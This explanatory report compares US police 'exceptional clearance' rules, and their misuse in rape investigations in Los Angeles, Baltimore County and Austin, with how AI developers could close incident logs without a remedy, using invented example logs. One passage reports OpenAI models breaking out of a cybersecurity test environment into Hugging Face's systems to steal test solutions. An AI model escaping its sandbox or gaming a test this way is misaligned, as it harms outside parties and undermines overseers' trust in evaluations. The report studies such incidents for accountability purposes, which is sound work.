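# Closing AI incident reports without a remedy: what police exceptional clearance shows and what reporting rules should require

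## What is exceptional clearance, and why compare it with AI incident reports?

Exceptional clearance is a category in United States crime statistics for crimes that a police agency counts as cleared without an arrest because something outside its control prevents one. In the usual example, the police know who committed the crime and have the evidence to charge him, but he dies before they can arrest him.

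Companies that build AI systems have a similar record-keeping problem. When a system harms someone, the developer may record the event in an incident log, which lists such events and gives each a status. Some of these cases will never end in a repair, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model or cannot reach the person who misused it, but they still need a status. The comparison is an analogy and does not mean that any AI developer has a status called exceptional clearance. The police category is useful because it has exact written rules and a long history in which, according to the National District Attorneys Association's *Arrest Rates, Clearance Rates, Successful Prosecution*, many agencies have stretched it far beyond those rules.

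### Two ways to clear a crime

The FBI collects crime figures from police agencies through its Uniform Crime Reporting Program. An agency can clear an offense in that program by arrest or by exceptional means, both of which the FBI defines in *Crime in the United States, 2007* (2008). To clear an offense by arrest, the agency must arrest at least one person, charge that person and turn him or her over to the court for prosecution. No conviction is required. The program counts offenses, not people, so one arrest may clear several crimes and several arrests may clear only one.

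Clearance by exceptional means has four conditions, and all of them must hold. The current wording is in the FBI's *2025.0 National Incident-Based Reporting System User Manual* (2025), which covers the system (NIBRS for short) through which most agencies now send a detailed record of each case:

1. The investigation has clearly established the identity of at least one offender.
2. The police have probable cause, the legal threshold of evidence for an arrest, to support arresting, charging and prosecuting that person.
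3. They know exactly where the offender is, so that they could make the arrest if circumstances allowed it.
4. A reason outside their control prevents the arrest, the charge and the handover for prosecution.

The agency then enters one of five codes for the reason. The table draws on the FBI's manual and on a State of Tennessee training guide that gives a short example for each code.

| Code | Reason | What it covers |
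|---|---|---|
| A | Death of offender | The offender dies in a traffic accident before the police can make the arrest |
| B | Prosecution declined | The district attorney refuses the case for some reason other than lack of probable cause |
| C | In custody of other jurisdiction | Another jurisdiction holds the offender and will not release him |
| D | Victim refused to cooperate | The victim tells the police that he or she will not take part in the prosecution |
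| E | Juvenile, no custody | The police notify a child's parents of a minor offense, such as petty larceny, without taking the child into custody |

A reason code is never enough by itself. In one of the Tennessee examples, an unknown assailant strikes a man from behind, and the man tells the investigator that he would not want to prosecute even if the police found the attacker. The agency cannot clear the case under code D, despite the victim's refusal, because nobody knows who the attacker is. Tennessee also asks for the victim's refusal in writing, or for very good documentation if the victim has simply stopped answering. Nor can an agency use code B if the prosecutor turns the case down because the evidence is too thin, since the agency then lacks probable cause. In a flowchart from the IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance (Data Element) in NIBRS*, the agency checks whether it has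 made an arrest, then whether all four conditions hold. If any of them fails, it enters "not applicable". A note on the chart adds that some incidents will never be clearable.

Some of the rules are looser than a newcomer would expect. Under NIBRS, agencies clear whole incidents, so if an offender commits a robbery and a rape in one incident and the agency clears the robbery, the rape counts as cleared too. Since 2011, an agency has also been able to use code C when another jurisdiction has arrested the offender for a different crime, so an exceptional clearance doesn't always mean that the offender went free.

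### Why the category exists

The FBI gives the example of a kidnapper who barricades himself in a building with a hostage and kills himself when the police surround it. The police agency reports the kidnapping and clears it under code A.

Without such a category, the agency would have to list that kidnapping as uncleared permanently, alongside burglaries for which it has no suspect. Anyone reading the figures would mistake a finished investigation for a failed one. This seems a fair reason to have the category, but it depends on the police having the suspect's name, the evidence and a location, because these show that the detectives did their part. An obstacle outside police control doesn't show this by itself, since almost every unsolved case has one.

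### Closed files and unfounded reports

Police departments also close investigations administratively, and the FBI tells agencies not to confuse this with exceptional clearance. A detective who has run out of leads may close an investigation this way, but the crime remains uncleared.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Detective Case and Suspect Closure Codes* (2025), a newsletter for its detectives, shows how one department distinguishes closed, solved and cleared cases. Its case system sorts cases as active, pending, closed or solved, with a range of numeric codes for the last two. Cases under six of the "solved" codes count as solved when the department tracks its own work but do not meet the FBI's criteria for a cleared case. The same case can therefore correctly appear as solved on a detective's workload report and uncleared in the national figures.

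Police use a separate label, "unfounded," for a report that they judge false or baseless. *Offenses Known and Clearances by Arrest*, a chapter in an online guide to FBI crime data, uses the example of a person who reports a stolen wallet and later finds it. No theft took place, so the agency removes the theft from its count. In the older summary system, which collects monthly totals, it does this by entering a minus one. If the person reported the theft in January and found the wallet in August, August can show a negative number of thefts.

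An exceptionally cleared crime still counts as a crime in the statistics, while an unfounded one is removed. Departments differ in what they classify as unfounded. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department uses the code when an investigation finds that no crime occurred, but also when a suspect turns out to be factually innocent. The second use seems odd, since somebody else may have committed the crime. NIBRS had no way to record unfounded reports until the FBI added a code for them in the 2025 edition of its manual. Denver's count of unfounded reports fell to zero around the time the city adopted NIBRS.

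### The clearance rate

These labels matter to the public mainly through one number:

clearance rate = cleared crimes ÷ (reported crimes − unfounded reports)

Suppose a town receives 200 reports of burglary and its police judge 20 of them unfounded, leaving 180. The police clear 36 by arrest and 18 by exceptional means, 54 in all, so the clearance rate is 54 ÷ 180, or 30%. Arrests alone would give 20%. If the police labeled another 30 reports unfounded, the rate would rise to 54 ÷ 150, or 36%, without any more arrests.

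The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports national clearance rates for 2025 of 47.4% for violent crime and 17.4% for property crime. Both rates combine clearances by arrest and by exceptional means, and the summary does not separate the two. Subtracting the estimated 413,991 arrests for violent crime from the 508,840 violent crime clearances would not give the number cleared by exceptional means, because one arrest may clear several crimes. A clearance rate can also exceed 100%, because agencies count a clearance in the period when it happens, whatever the date of the crime. For example, Los Angeles police cleared 271 murders in 2013, a year with 251 murders.

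The headline clearance percentage does not separate arrests from exceptional clearances, although the data to do so exist for most of the country. Monthly totals from the summary system cannot distinguish the two, but NIBRS records can, and by 2025 the agencies that used NIBRS covered 89.5% of the population.

### AI incidents and who records them

This report uses "AI incident" to mean an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a similar working definition, which includes both harm events and near misses. There is no agreed definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most of those written for policy, including the OECD's and the EU AI Act's, cover only harm that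 has happened.

The companies that develop, provide or deploy an AI system are mainly responsible for noticing incidents, because they hold the operating data. Automated filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, and slower checks review the stored records later. These methods miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. However an incident is detected, the developer records it in a log that outsiders do not normally see.

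Under the EU AI Act, providers must report "serious incidents" to national regulators. In California, developers of the most advanced models report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both categories are much narrower than "incident" in general, so a developer may log many events that no regulator ever hears of. Members of the public can also submit reports to independent collections such as the AI Incident Database. Wei and Heim regard these collections as a good first step, but find that they often lack the information others would need to learn from an incident, and that they lack support from industry and government.

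### Contained, remedied, closed without remedy, dismissed

In an invented case, a chatbot tells people with a heart condition to take twice the safe dose of a common drug. Two of them end up in the hospital, and the developer switches the chatbot off that evening.

The incident is **contained** once the harm has stopped, whether or not the developer has repaired or corrected anything. Switching the chatbot off mostly contains the incident, because nobody can get the bad advice from it any more. But the harm may continue if some users saved the answer and are still following it.

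The incident is **remedied** only if the developer has repaired the harm as far as possible, corrected the cause, and checked that the correction works. Here that might mean warning everyone who received the advice, compensating the two patients, finding out why the chatbot doubled the dose, fixing the fault, and asking the fixed version the same questions. If nobody had taken the drug, the event would be a near miss with no injury to repair, and the developer would only need to correct the cause and check the correction.

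The case is **closed without remedy** if the developer stops work on it without both repairing the harm and correcting the cause. This happens, for example, when the developer pays the patients but never looks for the fault, or fixes the fault but never contacts the patients.

Finally, the developer may have **dismissed** the case, meaning it closed the case because it judged that no reportable incident took place. For example, the conversation records may show that both patients got the dose from somewhere else. A dismissal is most like an unfounded crime report, and like an unfounded report, it can be correct.

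"Contained" describes the harm, while the other three terms describe what the developer has done with the case, so an incident can be contained and still open. Public information seldom shows how far a developer got. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public collections, used one media article for each entry, and sorted the responses that the articles described. They note that a reported response may be only an announced commitment or advice to users, and that they did not verify whether anyone carried it out or whether it worked. A news story that the company "took the chatbot offline" is some evidence of containment, but not of a remedy.

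These terms define two rates, both as a share of the incidents that the developer did not dismiss. The closure rate counts all closed incidents, remedied or not, and the remedied rate counts only the remedied ones. Like the police clearance rate, the closure rate combines two kinds of outcome.

### Where the two records differ

Police clearance counts focus on the offender, so under the FBI's rules recovering stolen property does not clear a theft. The definition of a remedied incident focuses instead on the injured person and the faulty system. An exceptional clearance also certifies, at least on paper, that the investigators finished their work, which "closed without remedy" does not. That label covers both a developer that did everything possible and one that lost interest. Police rules mark this difference by separating exceptional clearance from administrative closing. The report later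 considers how far the four police conditions could make the same distinction in an AI log.

Police departments want good clearance figures, but they are closing cases about crimes that other people committed, whereas an AI developer that closes an incident is judging its own product.

The FBI at least tells agencies what to count. For AI, Sidhu and colleagues list two questions as still open, which are when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. In the invented case, one developer might log a single incident for the faulty chatbot while another logs one for every user who received the advice, so they would report quite different closure rates for the same failure.

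## How did exceptional clearance go wrong in police work?

The best-documented misuse of exceptional clearance is in rape investigations. The victim often knows the attacker, so the police may have a name and an address early on. But they tend to lack evidence beyond the victim's account, and they may doubt that a jury would convict. Police can easily clear such a case under a loose reading of the FBI's rules, even though it is hard to finish.

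### Los Angeles

In *Policing and Prosecuting Sexual Assault in Los Angeles City and County* (2012), Spohn and Tellis studied how the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department closed sexual assault cases. Both agencies cooperated, as did the county district attorney, whose office decides whether to file charges. Spohn and Tellis had electronic records of rapes and attempted rapes reported from 2005 through 2009. They also read redacted files on 944 sexual assaults from 2008 (a sample of 401 from the LAPD and all 543 from the Sheriff's Department) and interviewed 76 detectives, 30 prosecutors and 17 survivors.

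Over the five years, the LAPD received 5,031 reports of rape or attempted rape. It cleared 12.2% of them by arrest and 33.5% by exceptional means. The sheriff's department cleared 34.7% by arrest and 54.2% by exceptional means. Its total of 88.9% was more than double the 2009 national figure of 41.2%. The study gives the sheriff's total as 2,891 reports in one chapter and 2,269 in others, but the percentages barely change.

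A large share of exceptional clearances doesn't prove misuse, since each case might have met the FBI's four tests (a known offender, probable cause, a known location and an obstacle outside police control). The 2008 files allowed a partial check, and the table sorts their exceptional clearances by how each case ended.

| How the case ended | LAPD | Sheriff | Does it meet the FBI's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
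| Police had not identified or could not locate a suspect | 4 | 76 | No |
| Police arrested the suspect, then the prosecutor declined to file charges | 40 | 53 | No, because nothing prevented the arrest |
| No arrest, and the prosecutor found the evidence insufficient | 55 | 77 | Disputed |
| No arrest, and the victim declined to cooperate | 26 | 61 | Yes, if the police had probable cause |
| Total | 125 | 267 | |

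The clearest failures are 76 of the sheriff's cases, which should have stayed open. Detectives had not identified anyone in 43 of them, and in the other 33 they had a name but could not find the person.

The cases with an arrest are a different kind of mistake. They should have been counted as cleared by arrest, but LAPD policy was to count a felony arrest that way only if the district attorney then filed felony charges. Spohn and Tellis asked the FBI, which confirmed that "charged" refers to booking by the police and that the prosecutor's decision is irrelevant. This mistake doesn't inflate the overall clearance rate, because the case counts as cleared either way, but it does hide arrests. Among the rapes and attempted rapes in the 2008 files, correcting it raises the LAPD's rate of clearance by arrest from 12.1% to 26.7%, and the sheriff's from 31.7% to 43.6%. The 12.2% in the five-year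 records therefore probably understates how often the LAPD arrested someone.

The first two rows together show that at least 44 of the LAPD's 125 exceptional clearances (35%) and 129 of the sheriff's 267 (48%) failed at least one of the four tests. The true numbers may be much higher. The files do not record whether the detective had probable cause, so Spohn and Tellis could not count how many cases met all four.

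### Asking the prosecutor first

The largest group in both agencies is cases that a prosecutor turned down before any arrest. In the process Spohn and Tellis traced, a detective who had identified a suspect took the file to a deputy district attorney without arresting him. The prosecutor asked whether the evidence would prove guilt to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt, a far higher standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. Office policy also required corroboration of the victim's account, such as an injury, a witness or DNA. If the prosecutor said no, the detective made no arrest and cleared the case by exceptional means, treating the refusal as the obstacle outside police control.

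In the 2008 files, detectives from the two agencies took 154 rape and attempted rape cases to prosecutors before making an arrest. Prosecutors declined 149 of them. The police closed all 149, clearing 148 by exceptional means and labeling one unfounded. These counts leave out 30 cases in which the dates of the arrest and the charges were missing or identical. Even if prosecutors had approved charges before the arrest in all 30, they would still have declined 81% of the cases brought to them before an arrest.

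One prosecutor estimated that the office rejected about 80% of the cases it received before an arrest, and said it sent most of those back for further investigation. If that is right, detectives cleared many of the 149 cases while they still had work to do on them.

Police have good reasons to consult a prosecutor before making an arrest. An arrest gives the district attorney only 48 hours to file charges and alerts the suspect to the investigation. Some detectives wanted a second opinion on what other evidence to collect. But others told the researchers that they presented cases to prosecutors to get them rejected. One prosecutor described asking detectives whether a case was a filing or a reject, and often hearing "a reject."

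Spohn and Tellis argue that these clearances were improper whether or not the detective had probable cause. Without probable cause, the case fails the second test. With it, the detective could have made the arrest, so nothing outside police control prevented it. The first half is hard to dispute, but the second depends on how one reads the rule. The 2004 FBI handbook that the agencies were using gave ten examples of outside obstacles. A prosecutor's refusal for insufficient evidence was not among them, but the list was explicitly incomplete. Code B in NIBRS covers a prosecutor's refusal unless probable cause is lacking, so it seems to include a case with enough evidence for an arrest but too little for a jury.

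It was also unclear who decided whether to clear a case exceptionally. Spohn and Tellis cite earlier research on Chicago homicides in which the police said that prosecutors decided and a prosecutor said that the police did. Both sides gained, because cases that prosecutors refused never entered their conviction rate and raised the police clearance rate.

### The 2018 investigation

Reporters from the broadcaster Newsy (now Scripps News) and two nonprofit newsrooms, Reveal and ProPublica, investigated how common the practice was beyond Los Angeles and published their findings in November 2018. Most agencies still used the FBI's older summary system, which does not separate the two kinds of clearance, so the reporters had to get the data from the departments themselves. According to ProPublica, they sent public records requests to all 103 agencies that served at least 300,000 people, asking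 for case-level data from 2014 to 2016. More than a year later, after suing one agency, they had nearly 70 datasets. They discarded those that did not give clear outcomes.

Scripps News' *Case Cleared* covers more than 60 agencies and 70,000 rape cases. Nearly half of the agencies cleared more rapes by exceptional means than by arrest in 2016. Police in Baltimore County, Maryland, reported clearing 70% of rapes but made arrests in about 30%. Police in Oakland, California, cleared 60%, with more than three exceptional clearances for every arrest. Police in Austin, Texas, cleared 51% and made arrests in 17%.

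These rates differ slightly from the FBI's because the reporters followed the cases reported in a given year and took their status as of 2018, while the FBI counts clearances in the year they happen. The difference is much too small to explain a gap like Austin's. A more serious limit is that the datasets show how often a department used the category but not whether each case qualified for it, which someone can learn only by reading the files.

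### A cleared case in Baltimore County

One such file, which the reporters read closely, began in November 2015, when a man in the Baltimore suburbs reported that his 13-year-old stepdaughter was getting inappropriate messages from an adult. A detective in Howard County, Maryland, worked on the case for nearly a year. The girl at first denied any sexual contact, but over several conversations she told the detective that the sender had driven from Michigan and had sex with her at a motel. The motel's records showed he had paid for a room on the three days she named. Because the motel was in Baltimore County, the case went to that county's police.

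The Baltimore County detective did not interview the suspect or try to arrest him. He phoned the girl's mother, who said she would talk to her family, and he got no reply to several later calls. In April 2017 he wrote to her that he planned to suspend the investigation for now. About two weeks later he closed it, and the last page of the file lists the outcome as cleared by exceptional means.

The following month, police in Janesville, Wisconsin, arrested the same man over an alleged sexual offense against a 16-year-old girl. He has pleaded not guilty. Police found photos of a girl from Maryland on his phones and alerted the authorities in her state.

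When the reporters asked about the clearance, a Baltimore County police spokesman said the department had not had probable cause. If so, the case failed the FBI's second test. The department reopened the case and then suspended it because the girl still did not want to take part. The detective had promised suspension in the letter, and a suspended case does not count as cleared.

Tom McDevitt, a retired Philadelphia police lieutenant who reviewed the file for the reporters, said that either Maryland department could still have interviewed the suspect or sought a warrant for his phone and computer. But a supervisor looking for unfinished cases would have had little reason to pick one that the department had already counted as a success. Correctly labeling the case as suspended would not have produced an arrest by itself, and the department might have left the file untouched anyway.

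### The Austin audit

In June 2016, Brian Manley, who later became Austin's police chief, used clearance rates to support a request for more funding. He told the City Council that the department's rate for violent crime was far above the national average. Austin reported clearing 51% of rapes that year, compared with 37% nationally.

Elizabeth Donegan, a sergeant who supervised Austin's sex crimes unit for nine years, gave the reporters a different explanation. She said the same commander had twice told her to go back to suspended cases and change their status, because Austin was below the national average for exceptional clearances. She refused, and the department transferred her in 2011. The next year, the share of rapes that Austin cleared exceptionally rose by more than half.

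After the story appeared, the department asked the Texas Department of Public Safety for an audit. State auditors examined 95 of Austin's exceptional clearances for rape from January, November and December 2017. ProPublica reported that the state chose those months because Austin had submitted large numbers of clearances in them. The result may therefore not hold for the rest of the year.

Of the 95 clearances, 30 failed the FBI's tests. According to ProPublica's account of the full audit, 17 of the 30 failed at least two tests and 5 failed all four. In those five, the department claimed a clearance without an identified suspect, probable cause, a known location or any outside obstacle to an arrest. Manley announced that 29 of the 95 were correct, which leaves 36 with no announced result. The failures were about a third of the audited cases and about half of those with an announced result.

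The department should already have known about the problem. Manley had defended its clearances by citing an internal review, which the department said had found them appropriate. KXAN, a local television station, obtained the review and found that the department's own staff had judged about a quarter of the cases improperly classified. Manley said the staff had not recognized the significance of their findings because few had a background in statistics. That explanation is weak, since a person needs little statistical training to see that one case in four is a problem, though it is possible that nobody senior read the figures carefully.

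The department retrained its detectives, added a supervisor to the sex crimes unit and promised to review its exceptional clearances for all violent crimes in 2018 before reporting them. It also introduced a computer system that requires detectives to answer four questions about whether a case meets the FBI's requirements before they can clear it exceptionally. The system should stop careless errors, such as clearing a case with no named suspect. It will do less to stop mistaken claims of probable cause, because probable cause is a matter of judgment and a detective under pressure to clear cases can answer yes.

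Manley also wanted an outside reviewer to examine rape investigations from the first emergency call to the closing of the case. Advocates for survivors objected to the department choosing its own reviewer. Donegan thought the classification errors were the easy part to fix, and that a deeper look would find investigations that were not thorough. Council member Alison Alter proposed that the city choose the reviewer in consultation with victim advocates. The reviewer would examine at least half of the sexual assaults reported in each of the previous seven years, and the city would publish the full report. The police department supported her plan.

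### The missing unfounded cases

The investigation also found a problem with "unfounded," the other label that can raise a clearance rate. NIBRS had no code for it at the time, so an agency that judged a report unfounded deleted the incident. When the FBI converted NIBRS records into the older format, the column for unfounded cases showed a zero when it should have been blank.

The FBI's data for 2016 listed no unfounded rapes for the police department of Prince William County, Virginia, but the department's own records showed that it had classified nearly 40% of its rape cases as unfounded. The reporters obtained records from 19 agencies, and seven had unfounded rates above 10%. Prince William County's chief ordered a review of 39 cases that the department had labeled unfounded in 2017, and the reviewers found that more than 10% had been mislabeled.

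Police are often right to label a report unfounded. Spohn and Tellis read the files of the 81 sexual assault reports that the LAPD judged unfounded in 2008 and agreed that 60 were false or baseless, but concluded that 10 were not false and 11 needed more investigation. A very low unfounded rate doesn't necessarily show that police are classifying reports correctly. The Los Angeles sheriff's department labeled only 1% of rape reports unfounded over five years, but officials explained that a deputy who was unsure whether a rape had occurred could file a "suspicious circumstances" report instead. That report never entered the rape statistics unless somebody later reclassified it.

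The FBI promised to act quickly. Soon after the first story, ProPublica reported that Edwin Roessler, the police chief who chaired the bureau's task force on the move to NIBRS, had called the gap "a crisis, an emergency." A federal task force had recommended in 1985 that the new system keep tracking unfounded cases, but neither the FBI nor the Bureau of Justice Statistics could explain why it did not.

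The advisory board that oversees the FBI's crime data discussed the issue in June 2019. According to the FBI's *Minutes, Criminal Justice Information Services Advisory Policy Board* (2019), Terry Fromson of the Women's Law Project, a public interest law center, told the board that the missing data removed an important measure of police performance. The board voted to add "unfounded" to NIBRS, but only after research and consultation on how to collect it.

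According to the FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025), the board recommended the new code in December 2020, the FBI director approved it in April 2021, and it reached the NIBRS manual in June 2025. States have until 2029 to adopt that version of the manual. The fast-tracked correction took more than six years to reach the manual and may take about eleven to reach every state. In the same bulletin, the FBI concedes that the gap had created skepticism about whether agencies were using exceptional clearances and deletions properly.

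Further changes may take even longer. In June 2025 the board recommended a five-year pause on new NIBRS proposals, to give agencies time to catch up with more than 30 changes it had recommended since 2019. The pause would not affect the unfounded code or anything Congress or the president orders. But if the director accepted it, a new proposal to tighten the rules on exceptional clearance would have to wait until 2030.

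### Misuse of the rule and faults in the rule

Police departments' defense is partly sound. Manley said that Austin's figures were high because so few victims cooperate, and victims do have good reasons to avoid a prosecution. Spohn and Tellis accept that a detective with a known suspect and probable cause may clear a case exceptionally when the victim's refusal to cooperate makes an arrest impossible.

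But a victim's refusal to cooperate can depend on how the police behave. Several of the Los Angeles survivors said detectives disbelieved or interrogated them. The two agencies there had not interviewed the suspect in 70% of the cases they cleared because of a victim's refusal. In Baltimore County, police counted unanswered phone calls and a letter to the girl's mother as a refusal.

In its written reply to Spohn and Tellis, the LAPD also pointed out that police do not control charging, since no case can go to court in California unless a prosecutor files it. The department disputed that the district attorney had a policy of screening cases before arrest, and said that its own detectives made the decision. It also objected to the FBI's reading of clearance by arrest, under which a department may count a crime as cleared once it has arrested and booked someone on probable cause, even if the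 prosecutor then finds the case too weak to file. That objection is fair, because a clearance counted this way can be poor evidence that the police have solved the crime.

Austin's police department also explained the 2012 jump in exceptional clearances as a coding correction. It said it had found older cases that it had wrongly marked as suspended when the victim did not cooperate. Manley called the change the right thing to do. He may have been right about some of those cases, but the state audit can't settle the question because it examined clearances from 2017. It does show that by then the department was making mistakes that made its clearance record look better.

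Misuse of the rule probably accounts for less than half of the gap between Austin's reported clearance rate for rape and how often it arrested someone. The rest comes from clearances that the rule may well allow. In 2016 exceptional clearances made up 34 of the 51 percentage points in the clearance rate. If they had failed at the audit's rate of 30 in 95, removing the failures would have lowered the clearance rate by about 11 points, to about 40%. That is still above the national average and more than double the 17% of cases with an arrest. This estimate is rough because the audit covered only three months of a different year, and the 36 unexplained cases could make the correction larger.

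In one Austin case, a University of Texas student reported in 2015 that a stranger had slammed her head against a wall and raped her in a parking garage. The police found the man, who said that she had consented. She said that prosecutors turned the case down because the forensic exam had yielded no DNA evidence. The police cleared the case by exceptional means in 2017, which they were entitled to do if they had probable cause. The student learned of the clearance from the reporters and told them that the term made it sound like a good thing.

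Training, a compulsory form and outside audits can reduce misuse, but they cannot do much about a rule that defines "outside police control" loosely and lets the department that benefits from a clearance decide whether it qualifies. Exceptional clearance was once much narrower. The FBI's 1929 handbook limited it to an offender's suicide, a double murder, a deathbed confession, and a confession by someone already in custody. In three of those four situations, a detective would find it hard to invent the obstacle.

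Better paperwork does not help readers who see only a single figure for all clearances. Spohn and Tellis recommended in 2012 that the FBI publish clearances by arrest and by exceptional means separately. They thought the combined figure gave police leaders little reason to deal with misuse, since the public could not see how many cases were cleared each way. The FBI's national summary for 2025 still combines the two.

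## How could an AI developer's log make unremedied cases look solved?

Austin's police counted exceptional clearances that did not qualify and reported them in the same figure as arrests. An AI developer could do the same with an incident log if it adopted a similar category and applied it loosely, though no published source shows a developer doing this. The police rule would be hard to satisfy if a developer copied it faithfully.

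### The police rule applied to AI

The table sets each police test beside its closest equivalent for an AI incident.

| Test | Police | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | They know who the offender is | It knows what caused the harm: a model version, a failed safeguard or a person who misused the system |
| Evidence | They have probable cause for an arrest | It has enough evidence to say what the remedy would be |
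| Reach | They know exactly where the offender is | It knows which people, copies of the model or accounts the remedy must reach |
| Obstacle | A reason outside their control prevents the arrest | A reason outside its control prevents the remedy |

Some cases would pass. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and then learns that it gives dangerous advice about drug doses. The developer traces the fault to bad training data, releases a corrected version and asks every company it knows is using the old version to switch. One company abroad refuses. The developer knows the cause, the remedy and where the faulty copy is running, but it cannot force the company to replace it, so it could honestly stop work on that copy.

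Many of the cases a developer would most like to close would fail at least one of the tests. Suppose someone opens accounts with stolen details, uses a chatbot to write messages that cheat people out of their savings, and disappears. The developer does not know who he is or which accounts he will use next, so the case fails the tests of cause and reach. If the developer replies that the real cause was a weak safeguard, which it has identified, then the remedy is to strengthen the safeguard. It can do that without finding him, so the case fails the obstacle test instead.

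Withdrawing a model does not by itself pass the obstacle test. If the developer chose to withdraw the model, it created the obstacle to correcting it. Similarly, a detective who decides against an arrest cannot cite that decision as the obstacle to making one. A court order to delete the model would be an outside obstacle, but the developer could still contact the people who were hurt.

The cause test may be harder for a developer than for the police. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* and found that one symptom could have several causes. A strange answer from a model may come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or the customer's own use of the service.

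Withdrawing a model can also make the cause harder to find. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. The results were published in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

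By then, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model most responsible. The investigators reported that they could not query it and that OpenAI had told them its own researchers could not either. OpenAI had an obvious reason to lock away a model that had just helped hack another company. The investigators still had transcripts, but they could not run the model again to see what made it behave that way.

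### An invented log

Suppose a developer receives 100 incident reports in a year and records them as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Status | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissed | 10 |
| Remedied | 36 |
| Closed without remedy, model withdrawn | 12 |
| Closed without remedy, actor beyond reach | 15 |
| Open | 27 |
| Total | 100 |

Without the 10 dismissed reports, there are 90 incidents. The developer has closed 63 of them (36 + 12 + 15), so its closure rate is 63 ÷ 90, or 70%. Its remedied rate is 36 ÷ 90, or 40%. If the developer announced only that it had closed 70% of its incidents, many readers would assume it had fixed 63 problems, when it had fixed 36.

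The reasons recorded for the other 27 closed cases do not show whether the developer was right to close them. "Model withdrawn" could mean that a court ordered the withdrawal or that the developer wanted to stop paying for the servers. "Actor beyond reach" could describe a known person in a country that will not cooperate, or someone the developer never identified. To find out, someone would have to read the files, as state auditors did in Austin.

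If the developer wants a higher closure rate but has no time to repair anything, it could wrongly dismiss 10 of the open cases or close them without a remedy.

| | Closure rate | Remedied rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log as it stands | 63 ÷ 90 = 70% | 36 ÷ 90 = 40% |
| 10 open cases wrongly dismissed | 63 ÷ 80 = 79% | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |
| 10 open cases closed without remedy | 73 ÷ 90 = 81% | 36 ÷ 90 = 40% |

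Closing open cases raises the closure rate more than dismissing them does, unless the developer disposes of every open case, which makes the rate 100% either way. If a log has N incidents, of which C are closed, closing d open cases makes the rate (C + d) ÷ N, while dismissing them makes it C ÷ (N − d).

Wrongly dismissing ten incidents also benefits the developer by removing them from the total. This raises the remedied rate too, although nobody has repaired anything more. A developer that published both rates would therefore reveal how many cases it had closed without remedy, but it could still hide incidents among the dismissals.

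Ten dismissals in 100 reports would not look suspicious. Chen and colleagues give a false alarm rate of 11.0% for generative AI incidents reported by Microsoft's automated monitors and 6.6% for those reported by people, or about 9% overall. Twenty dismissals would be roughly double the overall rate, and an outsider might ask why, but only if the developer published the number.

### What existing logs and databases record

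Little has been published on how AI developers record the end of an incident. The best evidence comes from the Microsoft study, which covers June 2020 to February 2024. Microsoft's incident system lists each incident as active, mitigated or resolved. The last two sound like "contained" and "remedied," but Chen and colleagues do not define them or say how many incidents had each status. They excluded active incidents and analyzed mitigated and resolved ones together. They also withheld the exact number of incidents because of company policy.

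For a smaller set of serious incidents with a detailed account of the cause, they recorded how engineers ended each one.

| What ended the incident | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvised steps | 22.4% | Engineers blocked a user who had bypassed a size limit and began enforcing the limit |
| The system recovered by itself | 19.7% | A monitor stopped detecting anything abnormal |
| Return to an earlier version or setting | 15.2% | Engineers restored an older version of the software that runs the model |
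| Change of settings | 13.0% | Engineers allowed more time before a request failed |
| Work on infrastructure | 12.1% | Engineers added computing capacity |
| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% | A customer rewrote the prompts |
| Change of code | 7.6% | Engineers removed invisible characters that could be used to manipulate the model |

Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents. Even if every code change fixed one of those bugs, nearly two-thirds of the incidents that bugs caused ended without a code change. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) similarly found that operational steps or self-healing, not code changes, resolved most of the serious incidents it studied in another very large system for running language models.

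This does not prove that the companies left the causes in place. Returning to an earlier version can remove a bug completely, and engineers may repair the code after the emergency. The Microsoft incidents were also mostly reliability problems. Half involved poor performance and over a third involved failed deployments, while only 14.5% involved bad output from a model. The study shows that a large company can record both the cause of each incident and the action that ended it. A reader with both could at least find the cases where they do not match.

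Public databases hold far less about how incidents end, because they depend mainly on news coverage and newspapers seldom check later whether a fix worked. The databases are large, though. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards that could plausibly have led to an incident.

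The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* invites developers to explain what happened, why it happened, and what they have done or will do to repair the harm and prevent a recurrence. A response that covered all of this would be close to a record of a remedy, but it would lack a check that the correction works. One of the database's examples is a statement by Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a California shopping center. The company apologized and described how it would make amends to the family but, according to the database, gave few details about preventing another collision.

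Few developers have accepted the invitation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found a tagged response for only 48 of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. The share was only 5.8% among incidents added since the tagging began in 2023. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response, often because they recorded the reactions of victims, lawmakers or other people with no responsibility for the system. The few official statements promised to learn from the incident but did not explain what the company had learned or would change.

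In a bulk reading of news articles, Popchanovska and colleagues found no reported response in 2,803 of their 9,705 entries, or 29%. That figure does not measure the rate of unremedied incidents, because it includes some articles that did not describe an AI incident and companies rarely publish their internal fixes.

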